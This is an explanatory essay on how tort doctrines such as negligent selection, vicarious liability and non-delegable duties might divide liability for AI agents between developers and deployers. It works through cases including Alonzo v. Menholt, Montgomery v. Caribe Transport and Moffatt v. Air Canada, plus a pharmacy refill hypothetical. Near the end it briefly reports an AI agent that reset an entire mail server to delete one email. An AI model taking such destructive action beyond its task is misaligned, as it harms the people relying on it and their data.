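# Negligent selection and the division of liability for AI agents between developers and deployers

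## How does the common law treat harm done by someone else's worker?

The common law, the largely judge-made law of the United States, England and most of Canada, has three main ways to hold a business liable for harm done by a worker it uses. Under negligent selection, a business that takes too little care in choosing a contractor can owe damages to a stranger whom the contractor injures. Under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if the employer was not careless. Some duties are also non-delegable, which means a business may hand the work to somebody else but stays liable if that person does it badly.

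Judges developed these rules for human workers, but businesses now also delegate work to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Often one company, the developer, trains and supplies the model or the agent, and another, the deployer, uses it for its own purposes. When the agent injures someone, the choice of rule can decide which company pays, and therefore how much incentive each has to spend money on preventing such injuries.

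### Torts and the parts of negligence

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which courts give a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, gives the example of a surgeon who amputates a patient's right leg instead of the left. The patient can sue for money. The primer lists compensation, deterrence and punishment among the purposes of such lawsuits. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so details vary by state.

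Most claims about careless work are claims in negligence, and the claimant has to establish four things:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Motorists owe reasonable care to pedestrians and other drivers. Doctors generally owe their patients something stricter, the care and prudence that prevail in the medical community.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning the level of precaution that a court requires. A driver who looks at a phone instead of the road has done so.
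- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is direct enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Defendants typically answer only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss that courts recognise. Bodily injury and damage to property qualify easily. Courts are less willing to compensate pure economic loss, such as lost revenue that does not follow from any injury to the claimant's person or property.

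Some lawyers count five elements because they list the two parts of causation separately. Either way, the claimant must show that the claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true, as Lawfare explains in a discussion of negligence claims against AI developers.

Strict liability, unlike negligence, does not depend on carelessness. The main example is products liability, under which the commercial seller of a defective product can owe damages without proof that it was careless. One reason courts give is that a business can usually bear or insure the loss more easily than the injured consumer.

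The elements of negligence concern the defendant's own carelessness, but a victim harmed by a worker may sue the business behind the worker, which may not have been careless. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), Lord Sumption said that liability in tort depends in principle on the defendant's own breach of duty. He recognised one true exception, vicarious liability, which is liability for another person's wrong without any fault of one's own. A vicariously liable defendant has committed no tort and may not even have owed the victim the duty in question, but courts make that defendant pay as a matter of public policy.

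A victim who sues a business over a worker's mistake can thus argue that the business itself did something wrong, or that it is liable for the worker's wrong. To prove the business's own fault, the victim needs evidence of what its managers did and failed to do. To prove vicarious liability, the victim needs to show that the worker committed a tort and had the kind of relationship with the business that makes it liable.

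### Employees and independent contractors

That relationship is normally employment. An independent contractor agrees to produce a result and decides how to produce it. Calvert Hanson (1995), in *Employers Beware! Negligence in the Selection of An Independent Contractor*, argues that the law treats employees and contractors differently because whoever can control how a service is performed must exercise that control or bear the loss.

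American courts decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor chiefly by who controls the work, though no single fact is decisive. Calvert Hanson lists other factors that juries weigh: whether the worker runs a distinct business, who supplies the tools, materials and place of work, how long the engagement will last, whether the worker draws a weekly wage or a fee for each job, and whether the worker can choose which projects to take.

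English courts put the question a little differently. In *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020), Lady Hale asked whether a self-employed doctor had been carrying on business on his own account or had been in a relationship akin to employment with the bank. Dr Gordon Bates had examined job applicants for Barclays in a consulting room at his home, and 126 claimants alleged in a group action that he had sexually assaulted them during those examinations between 1968 and about 1984. Bates died in 2009, and the claimants sued the bank. They won at trial and in the Court of Appeal, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that Barclays was not vicariously liable. Barclays had arranged the appointments, supplied the report form and chosen the questions, but Lady Hale observed that much the same would be true of window cleaners or auditors. Bates earned a fee for each report, received no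 retainer, could refuse examinations and had other patients and clients.

So a hirer can specify the task in some detail and still be dealing with an independent contractor, and a hirer is generally not liable for a contractor's wrongs. The standard American wording is in section 409 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. The Iowa Supreme Court quotes it in an opinion available on FindLaw. Under that section, a business that hires an independent contractor is not liable for physical harm that the contractor or the contractor's workers cause to others. In a 2018 decision excerpted by Alexi, a California appeal court explained that the rule exists because the hirer has no right to control how the contractor does the work.

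There is also an economic reason. William Prosser, whose treatise on torts Calvert Hanson quotes, regarded the work as the contractor's own enterprise, so the contractor is the proper party to prevent the risk and spread its cost. But he also set out the case for making the hirer pay. The hirer benefits most from the work and picks the contractor. It can insist on one with enough money to pay damages, and can demand an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it for what it has to pay. On this view, insurance against the contractor's mistakes is a cost of the hirer's business.

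The law reflects both arguments, which is why the general rule has so many exceptions. A California appeal court said in 1981 that courts follow the rule "only where no good reason is found for departing from it". That probably overstates how readily courts depart from it. In England, the Barclays claimants argued unsuccessfully for a broader approach, and the UK Supreme Court treated the distinction between employment and independent business as intact. Still, a business that contracts out its work cannot assume it will avoid liability for harm the contractor causes.

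### Three ways to reach the business

Negligent selection is only loosely an exception to the general rule, because the hirer is liable for its own carelessness. The hirer failed to take reasonable care to engage a contractor competent to do the work safely, and a third party was harmed as a result. Calvert Hanson groups negligent selection with other personal failings for which hirers can be liable, such as giving careless instructions and failing to inspect the work. A hirer that chose with reasonable care has a defence to the claim even if the contractor then did the work very badly. Some writers call the claim negligent hiring, and it can also arise from the choice of an employee.

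Under respondeat superior, careful selection is no defence. If an employee on company business negligently crashes a company car, the employer may owe damages to the people in the other vehicle, however good the employee's driving record was. The victim must still show that the employee committed a tort within the scope of employment, which is roughly the work the employee was there to do.

A non-delegable duty lies between the two. In *Woodland*, a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for an independent contractor, so the council responsible for the school was not vicariously liable for them. Her lawyers argued that the council had a duty not only to be careful itself but also to ensure that whoever ran the lesson was careful. The UK Supreme Court accepted that such duties exist, for instance where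 a school or hospital has a vulnerable person in its care, and allowed her claim to go forward. American courts apply similar reasoning to a railroad's duty to keep its crossings safe and to a shop's duty to its customers. Calvert Hanson describes the resulting liability as vicarious, while Lord Sumption insisted that it is personal. Either way, the hirer cannot escape liability by proving that it chose a good contractor.

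### The developer, the deployer and a wrong dose

All three rules assume a worker who is a person, or a firm made up of people. An AI agent is neither, although it does more than an ordinary tool. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts language models that produce content on request with agents that take an open-ended goal, draw up a plan and carry it out using software such as search engines and spreadsheets. The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Kolt notes that, according to the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, computer programs cannot at present be agents in this sense and are instruments of the people who use them. Some scholars dispute that, and the words "at present" allow for the position to change.

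The people and companies around the agent can be liable. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reduces them to the developer and the deployer, and treats the potential victim as a third actor whose behaviour may affect the harm. This is a simplification, since a single product may involve both a company that provides the model and another that builds the agent on top of it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) separates the two. But the roles of developer and deployer are enough to show the main problem.

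Suppose a pharmacy chain, the deployer, uses an AI agent to process prescription refills. The agent runs on a model trained by another company, the developer. The agent sends through a refill at the wrong dose, and the medicine injures the patient. The patient may not know that software handled the refill, and could hardly have guarded against its mistakes.

Each company could have reduced the risk. The developer can train the model to behave as intended, evaluate it before release, restrict what it will do, and tell customers where it tends to fail. The chain doesn't control the training, but it chooses which agent to use. It can test a candidate on its own past refills before using it on live prescriptions. It can also limit the agent's permissions, such as by requiring a pharmacist's approval whenever a dose changes, and monitor its error rate once it is running.

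Neither the developer nor the deployer can easily do the other's part. Gabison and Xian point out that users may struggle to spot or correct a defect in an AI agent, while providers cannot foresee every use customers will make of their product. Herbosch observes that a deployer could prevent most harm by verifying every output by hand, but that this would largely defeat the purpose of buying the system. For example, a pharmacist who rechecks every refill from scratch saves little time. But a pharmacy chain that relies on the agent blindly makes even a good model dangerous. Herbosch would therefore expect more care from a deployer the better it understands the agent and its limits, so the developer's disclosures also matter to the chain's own liability.

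The injured patient's claim against the chain could be decided in three ways. If a court treats the case as one of negligent selection, the result depends on how the chain chose the agent. A chain that tested it properly on refills would probably win, and one that bought it on the strength of a sales demonstration might well lose. If a court applied respondeat superior and treated the agent as an employee, the chain's testing would be no defence, provided the court could find that the agent had committed a wrong in the course of its work. English law does not appear to allow a court to treat an agent this way. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable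 if AI goes wrong*, which summarises the statement, explains that the chain could still be vicariously liable for a human pharmacist who used the agent carelessly. The third possibility is that the chain owes the patient a non-delegable duty. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), in its account of the taskforce's reasoning, says that the chain would then be likely to be liable for harm from the agent that it had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in using the agent. The taskforce had hospitals and employers in mind. Burges Salmon gives the example of a National Health Service trust, which could not escape liability to a patient by blaming the outside developer of a defective tool. A retail pharmacy also supplies medicine to people who depend on its care, but that does not settle whether its duty to them is of the same kind.

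## What must a victim prove in a negligent selection claim?

A patient who sues the pharmacy chain for negligent selection must prove that the chain itself was careless in choosing who, or what, would process its refills. Most American states recognise this kind of claim, and courts that define its limits usually start from section 411 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). That section makes a hirer liable for physical harm to third persons caused by its "failure to exercise reasonable care to employ a competent and careful contractor".

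The section covers work that carries a risk of physical harm unless the contractor does it skilfully and carefully. It also covers work by which the hirer performs a duty of its own to third persons, such as a shop's duty to keep its floors safe for customers. Read together with the American Law Institute's official comments, it requires the victim to prove that:

1. the work was of one of these kinds;
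2. the contractor lacked the competence or the carefulness that the work called for;
3. the hirer knew this, or would have learned it by taking reasonable care;
4. the victim's physical injury resulted from that same shortcoming.

In the recent cases, the parties have argued mostly about what the hirer should have found out and whether knowing it would have prevented the injury.

### A sugar-beet haul in Minnesota

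In *Alonzo v. Menholt*, Justice Chutich (2024) examined the claim in unusual detail for the Minnesota Supreme Court. Pedro Alonzo was hauling sugar beets in October 2018 when another beet driver, Alberto Lopez, crossed the centreline and hit his truck, seriously injuring him. Lopez was nearing the end of an all-night shift. Officers at the scene discovered that he had a suspended licence and an active felony arrest warrant. He also had several convictions for driving while impaired and recent speeding infractions.

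Lopez was an employee of Braaten Farms, a local farm. Braaten Farms was an independent contractor for Menholt Farms, a larger business that needed extra trucks each autumn because sugar beets spoil if they freeze. Menholt Farms ran its harvest around the clock. Darcy Braaten could drive one 12-hour shift a day, and Lopez drove the other.

Braaten Farms took Lopez on without an application, an interview or a check of his driving record. At some point Braaten asked whether he had a valid licence, and Lopez held one up about a foot away. Menholt Farms never asked how Braaten Farms screened its drivers. The two owners had known each other for many years, and Menholt Farms had used Braaten Farms for many harvests. Richard Menholt said that if his farm had known about the suspended licence, the convictions and the speeding tickets, it would not have wanted Lopez hauling its beets.

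Alonzo and his wife sued Menholt Farms, arguing that it had been careless in choosing Braaten Farms. They also brought a vicarious liability claim but abandoned it. Minnesota's highest court had never expressly accepted a negligent selection claim. When deciding whether to recognise a new tort, the court asks whether the tort is a natural extension of established rights, whether other states recognise it, whether it would conflict with existing law, and whether the protection it gives injured people outweighs any conflict.

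The court had already allowed claims against employers for careless hiring, and against hospitals for carelessly granting doctors the right to treat patients there. It had cited section 411 in the hospital case. The parties to a recent South Carolina case had disagreed only about whether 34 or 37 other states recognised negligent selection.

Menholt Farms and several business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the claim would undermine the general rule that hirers are not liable for what their contractors do. Chutich saw no conflict, because the claim makes hirers liable for their own negligence, and so did not need to weigh harm to the rule against the benefit to victims.

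The business groups also warned of cost, delay and pressure to settle weak cases. Chutich responded by setting out the limits of the claim at some length, and added that many businesses that regularly use contractors already have procedures for screening out bad ones. She expected the heavier duty to fall mostly on professional hirers, who understand the work and its risks. Her answer is plausible for a hospital or a construction company, but less obviously so for a family farm hiring contractors at harvest time.

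The Alonzos still lost. The trial judge had granted Menholt Farms summary judgment, ruling without a trial after finding that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. The justices split evenly on whether that was right, so the ruling stood. Minnesota recognizes the tort, but its highest court has not decided whether a farm in Menholt's position must ask a contractor about its drivers.

### How much the hirer has to check

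Under comment c to section 411, the care required in choosing a contractor "is proportionate to the danger involved in failing to use it". For work that needs no special skill and poses little danger, a hirer may assume that a contractor with a good reputation is competent. The hirer need not check whether the contractor deserves that reputation unless it actually knows of a problem. If the work is highly dangerous and needs unusual skill, the hirer may have to "go to considerable pains to investigate the reputation of the contractor".

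The hirer's own experience also matters. The Institute gives the example of an inexperienced widow who hires a builder to build a house. Courts do not expect her to know as much about local builders, or to judge them as well, as a bank that hires one to build the same house.

Hauling beets falls between the two ends of this scale, since many people can learn to drive a truck, but a loaded truck on a public highway can kill. The judges in *Alonzo* disagreed over which fact should count for more. The trial judge thought Menholt Farms had no obligation to look into Braaten Farms's hiring, because Lopez's record was "one step too far removed" from the choice of Braaten Farms. The judge asked why anyone would use a contractor instead of hiring employees if hirers had to look that far.

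The court of appeals was a little less categorical. It reasoned that the job needed no special skill, and that Menholt Farms had to inquire only if it had reason to doubt Braaten Farms. Judge Gaïtas, on the same panel, disagreed. She thought a jury could find that driving a large truck on public roads is dangerous enough to require some inquiry, and that Menholt Farms had relied on a personal relationship without knowing whether Braaten Farms was careful.

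Gaïtas's argument is more persuasive, at least where the possible injury is severe. A long friendship is some evidence of a contractor's honesty but not much evidence of how it screens its drivers, and Menholt could have asked about that in one conversation. Asking about screening is also much less burdensome than reviewing personnel files, which would take away much of the convenience of contracting out if every hirer had to do it.

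Processing prescription refills is like the beet haul in that much of the work is routine but a mistake can be fatal. But a pharmacy chain employs experts in that work and is more like the bank than the widow, so a court would probably expect it to investigate. A newly released AI agent may have little reputation to investigate, which makes the chain's own testing more important.

### What the hirer knew or should have known

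A victim rarely has direct evidence that the hirer knew its contractor was incompetent. The victim can instead prove that the hirer should have known, by showing that a reasonable hirer would have checked and that checking would have revealed the problem. In *Pacheco v. Coffman*, Judge Weinzweig of the Arizona Court of Appeals (2023) considered how much a missing licence helps to prove this.

Kathryn Coffman wanted to remove the fireplace from her cabin, and her nephew offered to do it for free. She knew that he had no contractor's licence and had once been sanctioned for contracting without one. He brought three men to the cabin, including Sergio Romero Pacheco. Pacheco struck the bottom of the fireplace with a sledgehammer, and it collapsed on his head. He needed almost three dozen stitches and later had trouble with his vision. The nephew said that he and another worker had warned Pacheco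 to start from the top, but Pacheco said the nephew had told him to start at the bottom.

The court rejected Pacheco's argument that Coffman's knowledge about the licence was enough to make her liable. That knowledge could make her liable only for harm that resulted from the lack of a licence, not for harm from her nephew's inattention. To hold her liable for his careless work, Pacheco needed to show that an investigation would have revealed that he had a reputation for it. Coffman also knew nothing about demolishing fireplaces, and the court compared her to the widow in the Institute's illustration. It added that hiring a contractor without workers' compensation insurance did not make her liable under section 411 either.

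The reasoning about the licence in *Pacheco* is useful more widely, although the case is not a precedent in Arizona and a relative doing a favour is a poor model for commercial purchasing. A missing credential may be a good reason to ask more questions, but the victim still has to show what the answers would have been. In the pharmacy case, the patient would need evidence that the agent was bad at refills and that a sensible check would have exposed this. Proving that the chain bought an agent without some recommended certificate would not be enough.

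### The harm has to come from the incompetence

To prove causation in a negligent selection claim, the victim must show that a careful hirer would have discovered the contractor's shortcoming and refused to hire it, and that the injury would then not have happened. Under comment b to section 411, the harm must also "result from some quality in the contractor which made it negligent" to entrust it with the work. Without this limit, a careless hirer would be liable for almost any harm the contractor caused on the job, since a contractor who was never hired could not have caused it.

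Suppose a contractor lacks experience and proper equipment but has always been attentive. A hirer that carelessly overlooks the inexperience is liable if the contractor injures someone through lack of skill. If the contractor instead injures someone through a moment's inattention, the hirer is not liable, because the contractor's past gave no reason to expect it.

This could have been a serious obstacle for the Alonzos at trial. Braaten Farms had failed to screen its drivers, and the Alonzos could have argued that even a basic check would have kept Lopez off the road. Menholt Farms could have answered that a driver with a clean record may also drift across the centreline at the end of a night shift. The incident report did not settle the matter, because its boxes for alcohol and controlled substances were unchecked and its entry for speeding was "unknown".

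The pharmacy chain could use a similar defence. Suppose it skipped testing, and tests would have shown that its AI agent often misreads decimal points. If the agent reads 2.5 milligrams as 25 and the patient is injured by taking the larger dose, the untested weakness has caused the injury. But if a doctor's office entered the wrong dose and the agent copied it, the chain's failure to test for decimal errors did not cause the harm. The patient would then have to prove that a careful buyer would also have tested whether the agent questions implausible prescriptions. So the victim needs to know in some detail how the agent went wrong, and the chain or the developer will often hold the evidence.

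### Whether the contractor must have committed a tort

Lopez was at fault in the ordinary sense because he left his lane. Victims can usually point to some such wrong by the contractor or its workers, but it is less clear that they have to. Section 411 does not separately require that the contractor commit a tort. Chutich observed that claimants will allege wrongdoing by the contractor "in most cases", and treated that wrongdoing and the hirer's careless choice as two causes of the same injury. To win, the claimant must prove that the hirer was negligent.

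Her opinion is most naturally read as treating the contractor's tort as common evidence in these cases, not something the victim must always prove. This makes little difference with human contractors. Negligence is judged by what a reasonably competent person would have done, so a contractor who does dangerous work incompetently has usually committed a tort, even if it was trying its best. However, *Alonzo* did not involve a blameless contractor, and a court faced with one might require the victim to prove a tort.

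This difference could decide cases involving AI agents. If the claim requires a tort by the contractor, a patient who treated the AI agent as the contractor would lose at the outset, because software cannot commit a tort. Under the reading that *Alonzo* supports, the patient could win by showing that the chain carelessly chose an agent unfit for refills and that the agent's unfitness led to the wrong dose. Respondeat superior would not let the patient avoid having to show a tort by the software.

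### Freight brokers at the US Supreme Court

A negligent selection claim reached the US Supreme Court in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, decided on 14 May 2026. Shawn Montgomery had parked on the shoulder of an Illinois highway when a truck veered off course and hit his vehicle. He lost a leg, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *No Longer a Free Ride* (2026). The truck's driver worked for a trucking company, Caribe Transport II. C.H. Robinson, one of the country's largest freight brokers, had arranged for Caribe to carry the load. Freight brokers find trucking companies, known as carriers, to move other businesses' goods, but don't own the trucks.

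Caribe had a "conditional" safety rating from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the agency that regulates trucking safety. According to Moghaddam's *A review of Montgomery v Caribe Transport II, LLC et al* (2026), Montgomery alleged that the agency had found Caribe deficient in areas including driver qualifications, drivers' working hours, and vehicle inspection and repair. He argued that C.H. Robinson knew about the poor rating, and therefore knew or should have known that choosing Caribe was reasonably likely to lead to crashes.

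The federal trial court and the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals dismissed Montgomery's claim without considering whether that was true, because they held that a federal statute displaced it. The 1994 statute, which Congress extended to brokers in 1995, prevents states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of carriers and brokers, but makes an exception for a state's authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Another federal appeals court had allowed a similar claim in 2020.

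The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. According to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d* (2026), Justice Barrett cited section 411 for the duty to use reasonable care in hiring a contractor for physically risky work. She reasoned that such common-law duties are part of a state's authority over safety, and that a duty to choose carriers carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. The claim therefore fell within the exception.

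The Court decided only that federal law does not displace such claims, not that C.H. Robinson was careless. The company had won in the trial court on the pleadings, before anyone tested Montgomery's allegations against evidence, and the Supreme Court sent the case back. The Court also left each state to define reasonable care for a broker.

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, agreed with the whole opinion but called the case close. The law firm Hanson Bridgett's alert, *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026), quotes the limits he stressed. Brokers that vet carriers reasonably and use reputable ones "should be able to successfully defend against state tort suits". He also expected ordinary causation rules to protect brokers from excessive liability, and did not think brokers would routinely be liable after truck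 accidents. But he doubted that Congress had meant to leave brokers' choice of carriers without any meaningful safety regulation. Only two justices endorsed these limits, and they do not bind state courts, but they are close to those that state courts already apply under section 411.

### The first large verdict after Montgomery

In July 2026, a Dallas jury awarded $604 million in *Lipe v. Lupus Superior*. The case arose from a 2021 crash in Mississippi in which a truck ran into stopped traffic, killing three people and injuring two. C.H. Robinson was again the broker, and the jury found it negligent along with the carrier and the driver.

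The dispute over C.H. Robinson's choice of carrier was largely about which safety information mattered. The claimants' lawyers showed that federal regulators had flagged the carrier, Lupus Superior, with unsafe-driving alerts for more than a year before the crash. *C.H. Robinson loses in $604 million nuclear verdict*, an article in the trucking magazine *FleetOwner*, identifies the broker's failure to consult carriers' federal safety scores as an influential argument. C.H. Robinson replied that Lupus Superior had a "Satisfactory" rating, which indicates adequate safety controls, and had completed nearly 270 loads for its customers without trouble.

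The head of the brokers' trade association objected that jurors had seen safety data about the carrier that brokers could not get, according to Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson hammered in $604M watershed broker liability case*. If brokers could not get the data, it is weak evidence of what C.H. Robinson should have known, although it may help to prove that the carrier was unsafe. The alerts would be much stronger evidence if a broker could have looked them up. The jury found C.H. Robinson liable even though the carrier had a good official rating.

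Only part of the $604 million verdict was for negligent selection. The jury assigned 45 percent of the responsibility to the driver, 32 percent to Lupus Superior and 23 percent to the broker, C.H. Robinson, according to *$604 Million Verdict Won in Fatal Truck Accident*, by the claimants' law firm, Arnold & Itkin. But the jury also found C.H. Robinson vicariously liable for the driver, partly because it regarded him as the company's borrowed employee. That raised the broker's share to 68 percent, or about $411 million. Even the broker's own 23 percent, about $139 million, may not be entirely for choosing the wrong carrier, because the claimants also presented evidence that the driver had told C.H. Robinson he was too sick to continue and that the company let the delivery go ahead.

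A Dallas County judge confirmed the verdict in October 2026, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. C.H. Robinson denies that it was negligent and said in July that it would appeal, so an appeals court may still reduce the award or overturn it.

Other rulings have gone in different directions. In June 2026 a federal judge in Texas sent another suit against C.H. Robinson back to state court because of *Montgomery*, although the claim there was for vicarious liability (Chiem, 2026, *Texas Judge Remands Broker Liability Suit After Montgomery*). In August a Texas court rejected an attempt to hold a shipper, the business whose goods were on the truck, liable when it had not hired the carrier directly. FreightWaves' *Shipper liability takes another Texas setback; CHRW plays offense* describes that ruling as the latest of several setbacks for such claims. The ruling recalls the trial judge's worry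 in *Alonzo* about extending a hirer's responsibility along a chain of contractors.

### What the claim cannot do

Some people injured by a badly chosen contractor cannot recover for negligent selection. Esposito's *A Court's Silence Broken* describes an Illinois Supreme Court case about a contractor that Union Pacific hired to dismantle bridges. The court saw a real question about whether the railroad had chosen carefully, but the injured man lost because he worked for a subcontractor and the court held that he was not a "third person" within section 411. California courts apply a strong presumption against similar claims by contractors' employees. Moghaddam points to a 2026 decision, shortly before *Montgomery*, in which a broker won on that basis. A pharmacy customer would not face this difficulty, because the customer is a stranger to the contract.

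Section 411 also covers only physical harm. It applies to a patient whom the agent poisons, but a patient whom the agent only overcharges would need another claim to recover the money.

The most important limit is that careful selection is a defence, however bad the result. Suppose the pharmacy chain investigates several AI agents, tests them properly and picks one that any sensible pharmacist would have approved. A year later the agent sends out a wrong dose and the patient dies. The chain's choice was not careless, even if the family can prove that the agent made an elementary mistake and that the chain saved a great deal of money by using it. To recover damages from the chain, the family would have to prove another failing, such as poor monitoring after the agent went into use, or rely on a rule under which careful selection is no defence.

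## In the analogy, who is the contractor: the AI agent or its developer?

A negligent selection claim requires a contractor whom the hirer chose carelessly. When a pharmacy chain buys an AI agent, it chooses both the software that will process its refills and the company that supplies it. A court applying contractor law by analogy could treat either one as the contractor. That decision would affect whom an injured patient could sue, whose competence the court would judge, and who would be treated as having control of the work.

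### If the agent is the contractor

On this view, the chain hires the agent much as Menholt Farms hired Braaten Farms. The court would ask whether the agent, in the version and with the settings the chain used, could process refills safely. The patient would look for evidence of the agent's error rate, known weaknesses and any test results. The developer's reputation would count only as a clue to the agent's quality. The chain would have most of the day-to-day control, because it assigns tasks, grants permissions and decides when a pharmacist must step in.

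A problem with treating the AI agent as the contractor is that the patient cannot sue it. The driver who caused the crash in *Alonzo* could owe damages himself, but the pharmacy's agent is software. The developer, as the company that made the contractor, is outside the hiring relationship, and the patient would need a separate claim against it.

### If the developer is the contractor

Here the developer takes the place of Braaten Farms, and the agent is the developer's instrument or, more loosely, its worker. The developer can owe a duty of care, breach it and pay damages, so the patient has a primary wrongdoer to sue. The chain is liable only if it was careless in choosing that developer. The court would judge the developer's competence, including how it tests its models and whether it warns customers about faults. The developer also uses training to control how the agent works, much as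 an independent contractor controls its own methods.

This could help the chain, because a hirer may sometimes rely on a contractor's good reputation. The chain could argue that it bought from one of the world's most respected AI companies and had no need to look further. That argument is much weaker if the agent is the contractor, since a respected company can sell an agent that nobody has tried on prescriptions. The trial judge in *Alonzo* accepted a similar argument, treating the driver's record as too remote from the choice of Braaten Farms. But a farm that hires a trucking business may not know who will drive, whereas the chain knows which agent it is buying and can test it first.

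Whether a developer resembles a contractor also depends on what it provides. If it runs a refill service and sends back finished refills, it looks like a contractor. If the chain licenses a model and runs the agent itself, the developer looks more like a tool manufacturer. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, illustrates the difference with LitAI, an imaginary literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The author's legal agent would be LitAI, the company. Someone who uses the software tool Cursor to update a blog has no legal agent, because Cursor acts under the user's name. A chain that runs a refill agent under its own name is more like the blogger than the author.

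### An AI agent cannot be a defendant

Unlike people and companies, an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, owe duties or be sued. It therefore cannot commit a tort or pay damages for one.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026, is the fullest English treatment of this point. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2026), the Taskforce is an initiative of LawtechUK, supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It set up a subcommittee on AI in December 2024 and consulted the public for a month in early 2026. The statement covers unintentional harm under the private law of England and Wales.

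The statement is not binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that judges have adopted earlier Taskforce statements, and Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find this one persuasive. English courts have not yet shown how they will handle such claims.

The Taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", but does not treat autonomy as a reason to make AI a legal person. It rules out vicarious liability for an AI system because a party can be vicariously liable only for the acts of another legal person who is itself liable for the harm. On this reasoning, even a much more capable agent could not commit a tort unless Parliament or the courts changed its legal status.

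A business might try to avoid liability by blaming the software, which would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Air Canada tried something like this before a civil tribunal in British Columbia in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case Desai and Riedl (2026) recount in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. In 2022 the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline then refused to give it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea.

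The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal therefore did not need to find that the chatbot itself had committed a legal wrong. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and a chatbot that answers questions about fares does far less than an AI agent. But a pharmacy chain that blamed its refill agent for a wrong dose would be making much the same argument as Air Canada.

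California's Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In a letter urging the governor to sign the bill, hosted by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters described it as a single operative sentence that clarified what even its opponents agreed should be the law.

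AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself, so the patient must still prove negligence or some other claim. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, also lets defendants offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The chain and the developer can therefore blame each other. Either could also argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent did. When the agent's behaviour was surprising, that argument comes close to the defence AB 316 forbids.

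The phrase "person or entity" could matter when a jury divides responsibility. In *Lipe*, the jury assigned 45 percent to the truck's driver. If an AI agent had been driving and California law had applied, the jury would presumably have had to assign that share to the companies and people involved, because it could not assign any to the software.

### Why negligent selection survives

If an AI agent cannot commit a wrong, its deployer has nothing to be vicariously liable for, and any proposal to treat deployers like employers has to solve this problem. Negligent selection instead concerns the conduct of the people who approved the agent without testing it. They and their company can be careless whatever the legal status of the software. The Taskforce saw "no conceptual reason" why negligence law could not apply to harm from AI failures.

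The claim is strongest if *Alonzo* is read as not requiring the victim to prove a tort by the contractor. A court might object that section 411 refers to a "contractor" and that software is not one. That probably wouldn't hurt the patient's case much, because a business must also take reasonable care over the equipment it uses. The patient could rely on ordinary negligence and ask the court to treat the section's comments as a guide to careful selection.

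Kolt finds another model in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which makes a principal liable for its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. This rule would cover more than section 411, because training is mostly the developer's job and supervision continues long after the purchase. The *Restatement* limits the principal's liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt is unsure whether that limit suits AI agents.

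Other parts of agency law would work less well. Kolt quotes another scholar, Matthew Oliver, who warns that if a principal's liability depends on how closely it controls its agent, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their AI systems. Under a negligent selection or supervision rule, failing to exercise control can itself be negligent.

A court that treats the agent as the contractor still has to decide what a competent agent would have done. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) argues that no standard for this exists. Licensing exams, professional codes and malpractice cases define competence for surgeons and lawyers, but AI benchmarks rank models without establishing what performance is acceptable in a particular job. Agents' failures can also be bizarre by human standards. The paper mentions an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete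 one email.

The objection is strong for a general-purpose assistant but weaker for an agent that handles refills. Pharmacies already have standards for dispensing medicine, and a court could compare the agent's error rate with that of the chain's own pharmacists. It would also need to compare how serious the errors were, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes could still make more of the fatal ones.

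### A software vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* tests the other mapping, in which the software company is the delegate. Employers use Workday's software to screen job applicants. Chang (2026) reports in *Algorithm as Agent* that Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through the platform. Every employer turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, but did not sue any of the employers.

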